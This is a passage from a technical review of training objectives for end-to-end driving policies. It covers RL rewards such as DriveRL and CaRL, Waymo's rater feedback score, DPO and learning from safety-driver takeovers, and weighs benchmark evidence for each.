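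The reward increases when a road user reaches goals or drives straight along the middle of the lane, and decreases when it collides, ignores a red light or stop sign, or moves abruptly. Each road user has different weights for these terms and receives them as an input. Some are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. Road users can't see each other's weights, so the policy has to cope with unpredictable behaviour from those nearby. A developer can later set the weights to produce a careful driver without retraining.

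Without any training on human driving, the same policy beat the previous best results on CARLA, nuPlan and a simulator built from Waymo's recordings. These tests define good driving differently, so fitting one scoring formula is unlikely to explain the result. However, Jaeger and colleagues point out that the policy's route in the Waymo-based test revealed which lane the human had used, so the policy had some information about human driving in that test.

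In simulation, GIGAFLOW's cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. That figure isn't comparable to American drivers' average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, because the simulated cars were surrounded by copies of themselves, all set to put safety first, and didn't rely on cameras, which can miss a pedestrian. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues make no claim about real roads.

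*TerraZero* (2026) reports the first policy trained only by self-play to outscore the planners designed for nuPlan, with a score above GIGAFLOW's 93.8 in reactive traffic. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compared self-play and imitation-trained versions of the camera-based planner DrivoR, starting both close to the road edge. The self-play version slowed down and steered back to its lane, while the imitation-trained version drifted off the road. This is a single illustrated case, but self-play should teach recovery from such positions because its cars often get into them.

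### DriveZero and the replayed human

DriveZero, from a team at the carmaker Xiaomi, is the clearest test so far of whether a reward can take a policy beyond its logs. Its teacher policy, DriveRL, drives in simulated versions of 922,703 nuPlan scenes and learns from the reward

$$r_t=h_t+(1-d_t)\Big(g_t+\frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6} q_{t,k}\Big).$$

Here $h_t$ is a penalty of 1 for a collision or about 2 for leaving the road, and $d_t$ is 1 if such an event ends the drive. The bonus $g_t$ is 0.5, given once, when the car comes within 1.5 m of its goal. The six scores $q_{t,k}$ run from 0 to 1 and cover crossing lanes, keeping to the centre line, kerbs, comfort, time to collision and speeding. The factor is 1/110 because a 22-second drive has 110 steps.

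As in the NAVSIM score, multiplication stops a good result on one criterion from making up for a bad result on another. Six scores of 0.9 give a product of 0.53.

DriveRL beat a replay of the human's own drive on all three nuPlan test sets:

| Test set | Human, replayed traffic | DriveRL, replayed traffic | Human, reactive traffic | DriveRL, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 93.5 | 95.2 | 80.3 | 94.3 |
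| Test14-hard | 86.0 | 90.0 | 68.8 | 89.2 |
| Test14-random | 94.0 | 94.5 | 75.9 | 95.0 |

The fairer comparison is in replayed traffic, where DriveRL leads by 0.5 to 4 points. Its large margins in reactive traffic are not evidence that it drives better than a person, because a replay of the person's driving cannot respond to the other cars.

Even there, the test has faults that affect a lead of this size. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 15 of GIGAFLOW's collisions in the 1,118 scenes of Val14 and attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other vehicles that ran red lights.

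DriveRL also relies partly on human driving. Its scenes come from logs, and its training goals are places where the human later drove, although it moves half of these to the nearest lane centres. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) removes this dependence too. It takes only the maps from nuPlan, places cars at random along the lanes and gives them goals 20 to 100 m ahead.

DriveZero's camera-based planner learned from DriveRL's paths and never drove in a simulator during training. With the same network and data, it scored 93.9 on NAVSIM when it imitated human paths and 93.6 when it imitated DriveRL's. The score rose to 94.4 only when DriveRL also demonstrated other routes through the same scenes, such as a turn that the human hadn't made. DriveRL's individual paths were therefore no better than the human's as training targets, and its main advantage as a teacher was that it could demonstrate routes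 missing from the logs.

### Designing a reward

A designer can calculate what a reward favours before training on it, as with a displacement loss. Suppose that a policy can either stay parked for the whole drive or set off, and that a crash would end the drive halfway. Without discounting, minor penalties or an imitation term, the rewards in this section have these effects. Cornelisse and colleagues' reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road:

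| Reward | Parked car earns | Perfect drive earns | Setting off pays if the crash risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 0 | 0 | Setting off never pays |
| Xiaomi team (DriveRL) | 1 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Jaeger and colleagues (CaRL) | 0 | 100 | Setting off always pays |

None of these thresholds would be acceptable as a rule for a real car. They show the direction in which the reward pushes a policy that cannot yet drive well. Jaeger and colleagues kept the crash penalty small so that early crashes would not teach the car to stay still. The thresholds do not describe how the trained policies drive, because a policy can also learn to drive carefully, and CaRL's reward is highest for a complete drive without infractions.

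Lu and colleagues' reward gives a parked car the highest possible total. Jaeger and colleagues point out that the policy trained with it learned to drive only because of the human data and because replayed cars run into a stationary one. When trained on the reward alone, the policy covered 71% of the human's distance. Roach's reward caused a similar failure when training used large batches. On many routes the car did not drive at all, because it could earn reward for its position and heading while standing still.

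Some cars trained on Roach's reward also learned to wait at green lights. They received rewards at every moment for standing still at a red light, and lights in CARLA are red for much longer than they are green. A car that waited through the short green phase could soon be rewarded again. CaRL's reward prevents this because a route offers only 100 points in total, however long the car takes.

Cornelisse and colleagues' policy drove recklessly when it trained without the human anchor, going very fast and squeezing through narrow gaps. It finished its drives in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds with the anchor. The reward contains no term for speed, but discounting favours early arrival. If the goal loses 1% of its value every tenth of a second, arriving in 3.8 seconds instead of 6.4 raises its value from 0.53 to 0.68, enough to offset a crash risk of about 10%.

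A policy can also learn to break a traffic rule when its reward doesn't penalize doing so. DriveRL's reward has no term for red lights. In a separate, smaller experiment, a version of the policy ran red lights in 3.9% of scenes where the human driver had obeyed them. Adding a red-light penalty cut this to 2.0%.

Policies trained in self-play interact only with copies of themselves, so they can learn habits that work with those copies but that other drivers cannot predict. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a car trained by reward alone slowed down in the middle of a junction, and the vehicle behind ran into it. Policies trained by reward alone also swerved more and accelerated more abruptly than people do.

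In reinforcement learning, the choice of training traffic matters as much as the reward. Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies only against replayed humans. These policies caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of tests with replayed humans, but in 0.8% to 1.2% of tests with copies of themselves. Waymo now considers traffic that reacts essential for reinforcement learning, although its 2022 experiment used replayed traffic.

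Findings on how much feedback a reward should give seem to conflict. Lu and colleagues had fewer failures with penalties that grow gradually than with a plain −1 for each accident, while Jaeger and colleagues did better after removing Roach's detailed feedback. The difference may be in what the feedback measures. Distance to the nearest car measures danger, whereas distance from a hand-written planner's choice measures only agreement with that planner. *DriveMLP* rewards closeness to the logged human, which has a similar limit, as does a NAVSIM score used as a reward if its rules omit a danger.

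### Do human logs hold a policy back?

The Xiaomi team argues that imitation limits a policy to the quality and coverage of its recordings, which show one choice per scene and few recoveries from danger. Training with a reward doesn't have this limit, because the policy can try actions that no driver in the data took and learn from the results.

Lu et al. and Cornelisse et al. doubt that reward alone is enough. Designing a reward for driving remains unsolved, and a policy trained on one can be technically safe yet unnatural. Driving depends on conventions, such as when to yield and how much room to leave, that nobody has fully listed. The reward and simulator therefore only approximate good driving, as the human's path does, and a stronger optimiser will exploit more of their faults.

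The nuPlan results support the Xiaomi team up to a point. Policies trained without imitation now beat those trained on human paths by a wide margin in reactive traffic, which is hard to explain if logs contain everything a policy needs. But DriveRL's reward covers everything nuPlan's score measures: collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, speeding and comfort. The policy was therefore trained directly for much of what the test measures, while the human drivers were trying to reach a destination without regard to the score.

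This overlap can hide red-light violations, which nuPlan does not penalize. When the Xiaomi team added a red-light penalty to the reward, the policy broke the law about half as often, but its nuPlan scores fell by 1.2 to 3.1 points on all six tests. A team choosing its reward by nuPlan score would have dropped the penalty. The published DriveRL, which outscores the replayed human driver, was trained without the penalty.

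CaRL's reward was designed to have the same optimum as CARLA's driving score, so its CARLA result has a similar overlap between reward and test metric. DriveZero's camera-based planner chooses among its plans by their predicted NAVSIM sub-scores. Its NAVSIM score of 95.3, compared with 94.8 for the human, is therefore weak evidence of superhuman driving. Its result on HUGSIM is more informative because it did not train there. With extra simulated scenes, it scored 46.6, compared with 38.1 for a version of DrivoR that learned from human data and extra scenes from the same source. The two planners use different vision networks, which may account for part of the gap.

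Cornelisse and colleagues' experiment bears most directly on the disagreement, because they varied the amount of human data. They tested each policy on 10,000 held-out scenes with replayed human traffic:

| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions | Leaves the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
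| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play training cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. The share of those collisions that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, enough for a serious risk of injury, fell from 23% to 2%. However, the policy left the road slightly more often. The human data contributed something the simple reward lacked, but very little of it was enough, and imitation alone did worse even with 52 days of driving.

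More human data did not help much beyond the first half hour. The basic conventions may be quick to learn, or the small anchor network may have been unable to learn more. The test also may not show what the extra data would add, since replayed drivers can't show annoyance or confusion. On a separate measure of resemblance to human driving, imitation still scored highest at 0.755, compared with 0.725 for self-play with the anchor and 0.680 for self-play without it.

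None of these experiments measured safety among real drivers. Xiaomi has run DriveRL on a small fleet and demonstrated it on a crowded city road, using a version trained with self-play for more natural interactions. On nuPlan, self-play had made almost no difference, with an average score of 93.1 compared with 93.0. The Xiaomi team says this is because nuPlan's simulated traffic follows simple rules, so interacting well with people does not improve the score.

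## Putting human judgement into the objective

The reward used to train DriveRL had no term for red lights, and the policy ran some of them. Whoever writes a reward has to anticipate each fault, but people can often recognise bad driving when they see it.

A driving log shows what one driver did, whether or not anyone would call it good driving. A driver may follow closely every morning despite knowing it is dangerous. To find out what people consider good driving, a developer has to ask them to grade or compare plans, or record when they take over from a driving policy.

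### Whose driving to copy

The cheapest way to apply judgement is to choose which drivers to imitate. Take an invented road with a 50 km/h limit, where 40% of drivers keep to the limit and 60% drive at 58 km/h. With perfect training, the policy would drive at these speeds:

| Training data | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| All drives | 54.8 km/h | 58 km/h |
| Fast drives at half weight | 53.4 km/h | 50 km/h |
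| Fast drives removed | 50 km/h | 50 km/h |

Halving the weight of the fast drives is enough to stop the policy from speeding under absolute error, because they then make up only 43% of the total weight. Under squared error, the policy still speeds. Removing the fast drives works with either loss, but it can distort the data. If people keep to the limit mainly in heavy traffic, removing the fast drives also removes most examples of driving on an open road.

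Close following is harder to filter out because it rarely ends badly. Suppose a driver follows 16 m behind another car at 20 m/s. If the car in front brakes hard and the driver brakes equally hard one second later, the driver needs a gap of 20 m to avoid a crash. But the car in front seldom brakes like that, so a filter that removes only crashes would keep nearly all such drives, and a useful filter has to measure the gap itself. If these drives stay in the data, the imitation loss penalises a safer policy. Slowing by 2 m/s to open the gap gives a displacement error of 4.5 m, which is more than the error from braking too late in the earlier braking scene.

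Developers select their demonstrators. Tesla says its network imitates high-quality, safe driving, and Waymo's scaling study used the company's own safety drivers. Neither source shows how much the selection helped. The CARLA study *LEAD* comes closer to showing this, since its biggest gain on long routes came from switching to an expert that reacted only to things the policy could sense. The best driver to copy may therefore be one who acts on information the policy also has, rather than the most skilled one.

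### Grading plans that nobody drove

Waymo's 2025 dataset for end-to-end driving adds people's judgements to the logs. It contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, in 11 categories such as roadworks, cyclists, debris and vehicles cutting in. Xu, Lin and colleagues found the segments by searching Waymo's logs with rules and a language model, then having reviewers check the results. In a trial on 6.4 million miles, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles and the reviewers accepted 30% of those, or about 0.03% of the total. The trial supports this figure over the frequency of under 0.003% given on Waymo's competition page, *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*.

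The grading works like this:

1. A rater watches the segment and marks the critical moment, the earliest frame in which the event is visible and the car has started to respond.
2. A motion-prediction model generates up to 64 five-second plans from that moment. Software reduces them to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12.
3. The rater picks three plans, at least one of which has to be good driving.
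4. Each plan starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or poor efficiency. Raters can deduct more when a plan has several faults at once.

As a side effect of the first step, the car's recent motion reveals part of the answer, because the car has already started to respond. This may help explain why a planner without cameras gets 90% of the human score on this test.

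### The rater feedback score

A policy's plan rarely coincides with one that a rater graded, so the rater feedback score (RFS) falls with distance from the graded plans:

$$s\times 0.1^{\,\max\left(\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)-1,\ 0\right)} .$$

Here $s$ is the rater's grade for the reference plan, $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ are the lengthwise and sideways distances from that plan, and $\tau_{\text{lng}}$ and $\tau_{\text{lat}}$ are the tolerances. At full speed, the lengthwise tolerance grows from 4 m at three seconds to 7.2 m at five, and the sideways tolerance grows from 1 m to 1.8 m. Waymo made the lengthwise tolerance larger because cameras measure depth poorly.

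These are the scores at three seconds for a plan that runs to one side of a plan graded 10:

| Distance sideways | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.9 m | 10 |
| 1.2 m | $10\times0.1^{0.2}=6.3$ |
| 1.5 m | $10\times0.1^{0.5}=3.2$, raised to the minimum of 4 |

The final score averages the results at three and five seconds, then averages over the 11 categories. Small departures from a good plan don't lower the score, and waiting behind a cyclist can score as highly as overtaking if a rater approved of both. But a sensible plan that is unlike all three graded plans gets the minimum score.

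Because of the lengthwise tolerance, the score can also fail to reflect a crash. In the braking scene, the best plan stops 2.5 m short of the hazard. A plan that brakes half a second late needs 5 m more to stop, so it hits the hazard. At 10 m/s the tolerance is about 3.8 m at three seconds and 6.8 m at five, so the late plan scores 4.8 and 10, an average of 7.4.

If the rater had also graded a late-braking plan and given it 4, the policy's score would depend on which version of RFS was used. The rule on the competition page counts only the closest graded plan, so the policy would score 4. The formula in the dataset paper takes the highest score over all three graded plans, so the crash would still score 7.4. A team that uses RFS as a reward should check which rule its code applies.

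RFS also affects how likely a hazard must be before braking is the better choice. Suppose a rater gives 10 to the right choice in the braking scene, 4 to driving into the hazard, and 9 to braking for nothing. If a hazard is present in a share $p$ of such scenes, always braking scores $9+p$ on average and never braking scores $10-6p$. Braking is better when $p$ is above about 14%, compared with 50% for displacement error. If raters deduct another point for needless braking because it is inefficient, the threshold rises to 25%.

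### Do displacement error and RFS agree?

Xu, Lin and colleagues compared the two measures on 19 competition entries and found them only loosely related. WayNet had one of the lowest displacement errors, 2.8 m, but a much lower RFS than most entries. HMVLM had a worse displacement error than many entries but an RFS near the top.

The competition measures displacement from the plan that the rater graded highest, not from the log. Poor driving in the logs therefore can't explain the disagreement, which must come from how RFS treats tolerances and alternative plans. When the graded plans were simulated, the plan with the highest rater grade was also the best by closed-loop measures 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the plan with the lowest displacement error.

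*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the logged drives score 8.13 out of 10 on the validation scenes. This is some evidence that the driving recorded on the road falls short of what people judge to be best. The score isn't a grade for human drivers, because some of the recordings show Waymo's own system driving, and even a rater's favourite plan doesn't always get 10.

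### Post-training on distance or on grades

Two competition entries let us compare the measures as training objectives. Poutine and the model described in *AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) both build on Qwen2.5, a family of models that handle text and images. Both first learned to drive by imitation and were then trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the policy samples several plans for the same scene, and training makes plans that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

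AutoVLA's reward was based on displacement error, and it scored 7.56 on the hidden test scenes. Poutine, which was rewarded for RFS and for formatting its answer correctly, scored 7.99. Xu, Lin and colleagues attribute Poutine's larger gain from reinforcement learning mainly to its reward.

However, Poutine's reinforcement stage accounts for at most 0.08 of the 0.43-point difference between the two models, because Poutine already scored 7.91 before that stage. The models also learned from different driving data and written explanations. Zhou and colleagues report that AutoVLA had the highest RFS in the competition's most challenging category in May 2025, despite its displacement reward.

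Poutine's own gain is better evidence. It took only 479 graded scenes and 12 hours on four GPUs. In a separate test, Rowe and colleagues trained on 416 of those scenes, and the score also rose on the other 63. But the reward was also the test metric, so the gain is weak evidence of safer driving on the road.

The imitation data mattered more. Before reinforcement, Poutine scored 7.95 on the validation scenes when trained on Waymo's data alone. Adding 83 hours of ordinary driving from Japan, where people drive on the left, raised this to 8.12. Training on the Japanese data alone gave 7.74. Everyday driving logs, even from another country, therefore contain much of what raters reward.

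As of October 2026, the best published test score is 8.135, from Seo and Joa's *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026). They left NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 unchanged and used the grades on 120 scenes to train a small controller that sets how strongly the model's written explanation influences its plan. On 358 other scenes, the controller raised the score from 8.24 to 8.30, so nearly all of the performance came from the original model. Fine-tuning the part of Alpamayo that generates plans lowered the score to 8.19. With so few graded scenes, a small adjustment may be safer than fine-tuning the planner.

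### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two plans is better than to give each a number. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from language-model training, learns from such comparisons without a separate reward model. For a preferred plan $w$ and a rejected plan $l$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right),$$

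where $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives a plan, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before this training, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the policy may move from its starting point.

With $\beta=1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22 if training doubles the preferred plan's probability from 10% to 20% and halves the rejected plan's from 30% to 15%. It falls by the same amount if the preferred plan drops from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 30% to 3.75%. The loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other, so training can make the preferred plan less likely and shift probability to plans that nobody compared.

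Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), in *VL-DPO*, tested DPO on a Waymo motion model. To avoid paying for human comparisons, they had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, look at camera images and 12 plans drawn on an overhead map, then choose the best. Each scene gave 11 pairs, with the chosen plan preferred over each of the others. Displacement error here is the distance from the plan that human raters liked best:

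| Training | RFS | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| Gemini's preferences only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitating the top-graded plan | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation, then human preferences | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation, then Gemini's preferences | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

Training on preferences alone moved the plans further from the raters' favourite, as the example suggests can happen. Imitating that favourite worked better, and training on preferences helped most after imitation. Part of the gain from imitation may come simply from training on Waymo's difficult scenes, which the original model had not specialised in.

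Gemini's preferences led to a higher RFS than the human ones, but this doesn't mean its judgement is better. Gemini supplied up to 11 comparisons per scene, while the human grades supplied three. When Gemini just picked one of the original model's plans, its choices scored 7.30, barely above the 7.23 for the model's most probable plan.

Preference training doesn't have to involve human opinion. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes *DriveDPO* as building its preference pairs from closeness to the human path and simulated safety scores. Such a method inherits the gaps in those scores, just as a reward based on them would.

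### Learning from takeovers

A safety driver who takes the wheel provides a judgement as well as a demonstration. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) developed this idea as Expert Intervention Learning. The policy's actions count as good enough while the driver leaves it alone, and the situation just before a takeover counts as bad. The driver's actions after taking over show how to get back to a good situation. With DAgger, by contrast, the expert must label every situation the policy reaches.

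In real and simulated driving tests, the method learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control. It needs so little because it also treats the time when the expert doesn't intervene as feedback. However, the policy learns only to drive well enough to avoid an intervention, which is a lower standard than driving as well as the expert.

*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) combined learning from takeovers with learning from preferences in the CARLA simulator. The supervisor was a rule-based program with perfect information about the scene. It took over for two seconds whenever it predicted a collision or its steering differed too much from the policy's. The policy first learned to imitate these corrections, then to prefer the program's action to its own most likely one.

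After repeated rounds, the driving score rose from 61.8 to 71.4 and the success rate from 25% to 41%. Average displacement error rose slightly, from 0.87 m to 0.91 m, even though the policy drove better.

The separate contributions of imitation and preferences are less certain. After one round, imitation alone scored 63.6, preferences alone 63.4, and both together 65.9. These differences are smaller than the five points by which repeated CARLA runs can differ. The policy also still got stuck after stopping, so Liu and colleagues had to add a rule that presses the throttle after 2.5 seconds at a standstill. That rule alone had raised the score by 5.5 points before any takeover training.

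### Correcting late takeovers

Human drivers are less reliable supervisors than Liu and colleagues' program. They may take over when the policy's plan was fine, or take over too late. Ren, Zeng and colleagues studied this problem with 11,162 takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Imitating the recordings directly would teach the policy to repeat its own mistake until the driver took over.

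Their method changes the imitation target in four steps:

1. It creates alternatives by starting the driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, and by varying the policy's own plans.
2. It trains a scorer to prefer plans close to the recorded path in normal driving. In the six seconds before a takeover, the scorer learns to rate the recorded path below the alternatives.
3. It replaces the recorded path in those six seconds, but only if an alternative scores clearly higher.
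4. It retrains the planner to imitate the resulting targets.

The second step doesn't require anyone to label which alternative was right. It uses the loss $\log(1+e^{\,s^*-\tilde s})$, where $s^*$ is the recorded path's score and $\tilde s$ is a kind of average of the alternatives' scores. The loss is 1.31 if the recorded path scores one point above that average and 0.31 if it scores one point below.

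Ren and colleagues tested the results in closed loop on 587 scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. A drive succeeded if it produced valid plans and hit no road user, obstacle or kerb:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Deployed policy | 70.9% |
| Imitating the takeovers directly | 75.3% |
| Using the scorer as a reward | 77.3% |
| Imitating corrected targets | 81.6% |

Training on the corrected targets gained 37 more scenes than direct imitation did. In one scene, the original policy hit a pedestrian, while the retrained policy braked earlier and harder and stopped in time.

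The size of the gain depends heavily on the settings. The success rate was only 75.9% when corrections were shifted by up to 1.5 seconds instead of 2.5. It was 73.2%, below direct imitation, without random variations of the policy's plans. Replacing targets more freely also did slightly worse than replacing about a third of them. Another team would probably need to tune the method and run the final test on scenes not used for tuning.

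### Whose judgement, and of what?

Waymo's raters see more than a driver does, because their tool lets them move through the segment and see what other road users did next. If no child steps out from behind a parked van, a rater can deduct a point for unnecessary braking, although slowing down may have been wise given what the driver could see. Instructing raters to judge from the information available at the critical moment would reduce this hindsight bias, but they would need a view that hides what happened next.

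Human raters judge five-second plans drawn on a screen, so they can't feel the braking. The traffic they see is replayed, which has the same drawbacks here as in simulation. A plan may also look fine to them even if it leaves the car badly placed ten seconds later.

Takeovers reflect the driver's experience, but they mix safety with convenience. In Ren and colleagues' data, 36% of takeovers concerned navigation, such as missing a turn, and another 34% concerned lane changes. Some of these were dangerous, but a driver may also take over to choose a faster lane. The absence of a takeover is ambiguous too. A driver who habitually follows closely may tolerate a policy that does the same and override one that leaves a safer gap, in which case the objective would again favour the habits in the logs.

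People also disagree about how much caution is right. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* warns that preference labels depend on the raters' instructions and on how the scenario is presented. Waymo chose to deduct as much for one safety fault as for needless braking and inefficiency together, unless the rater deducts more. Averaging over raters doesn't settle these disagreements. If half prefer to overtake a cyclist and half prefer to wait, both plans get a middling score, even though each would satisfy half the raters.

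A developer can instead make caution an adjustable setting, as GIGAFLOW does by giving each car its own reward weights. Raters' disagreements could then help define the range of acceptable driving styles, which would exclude faults that nearly all raters reject. Someone still has to choose the setting a car uses on the road, and a passenger in a hurry may want less caution than a cyclist in the next lane would.
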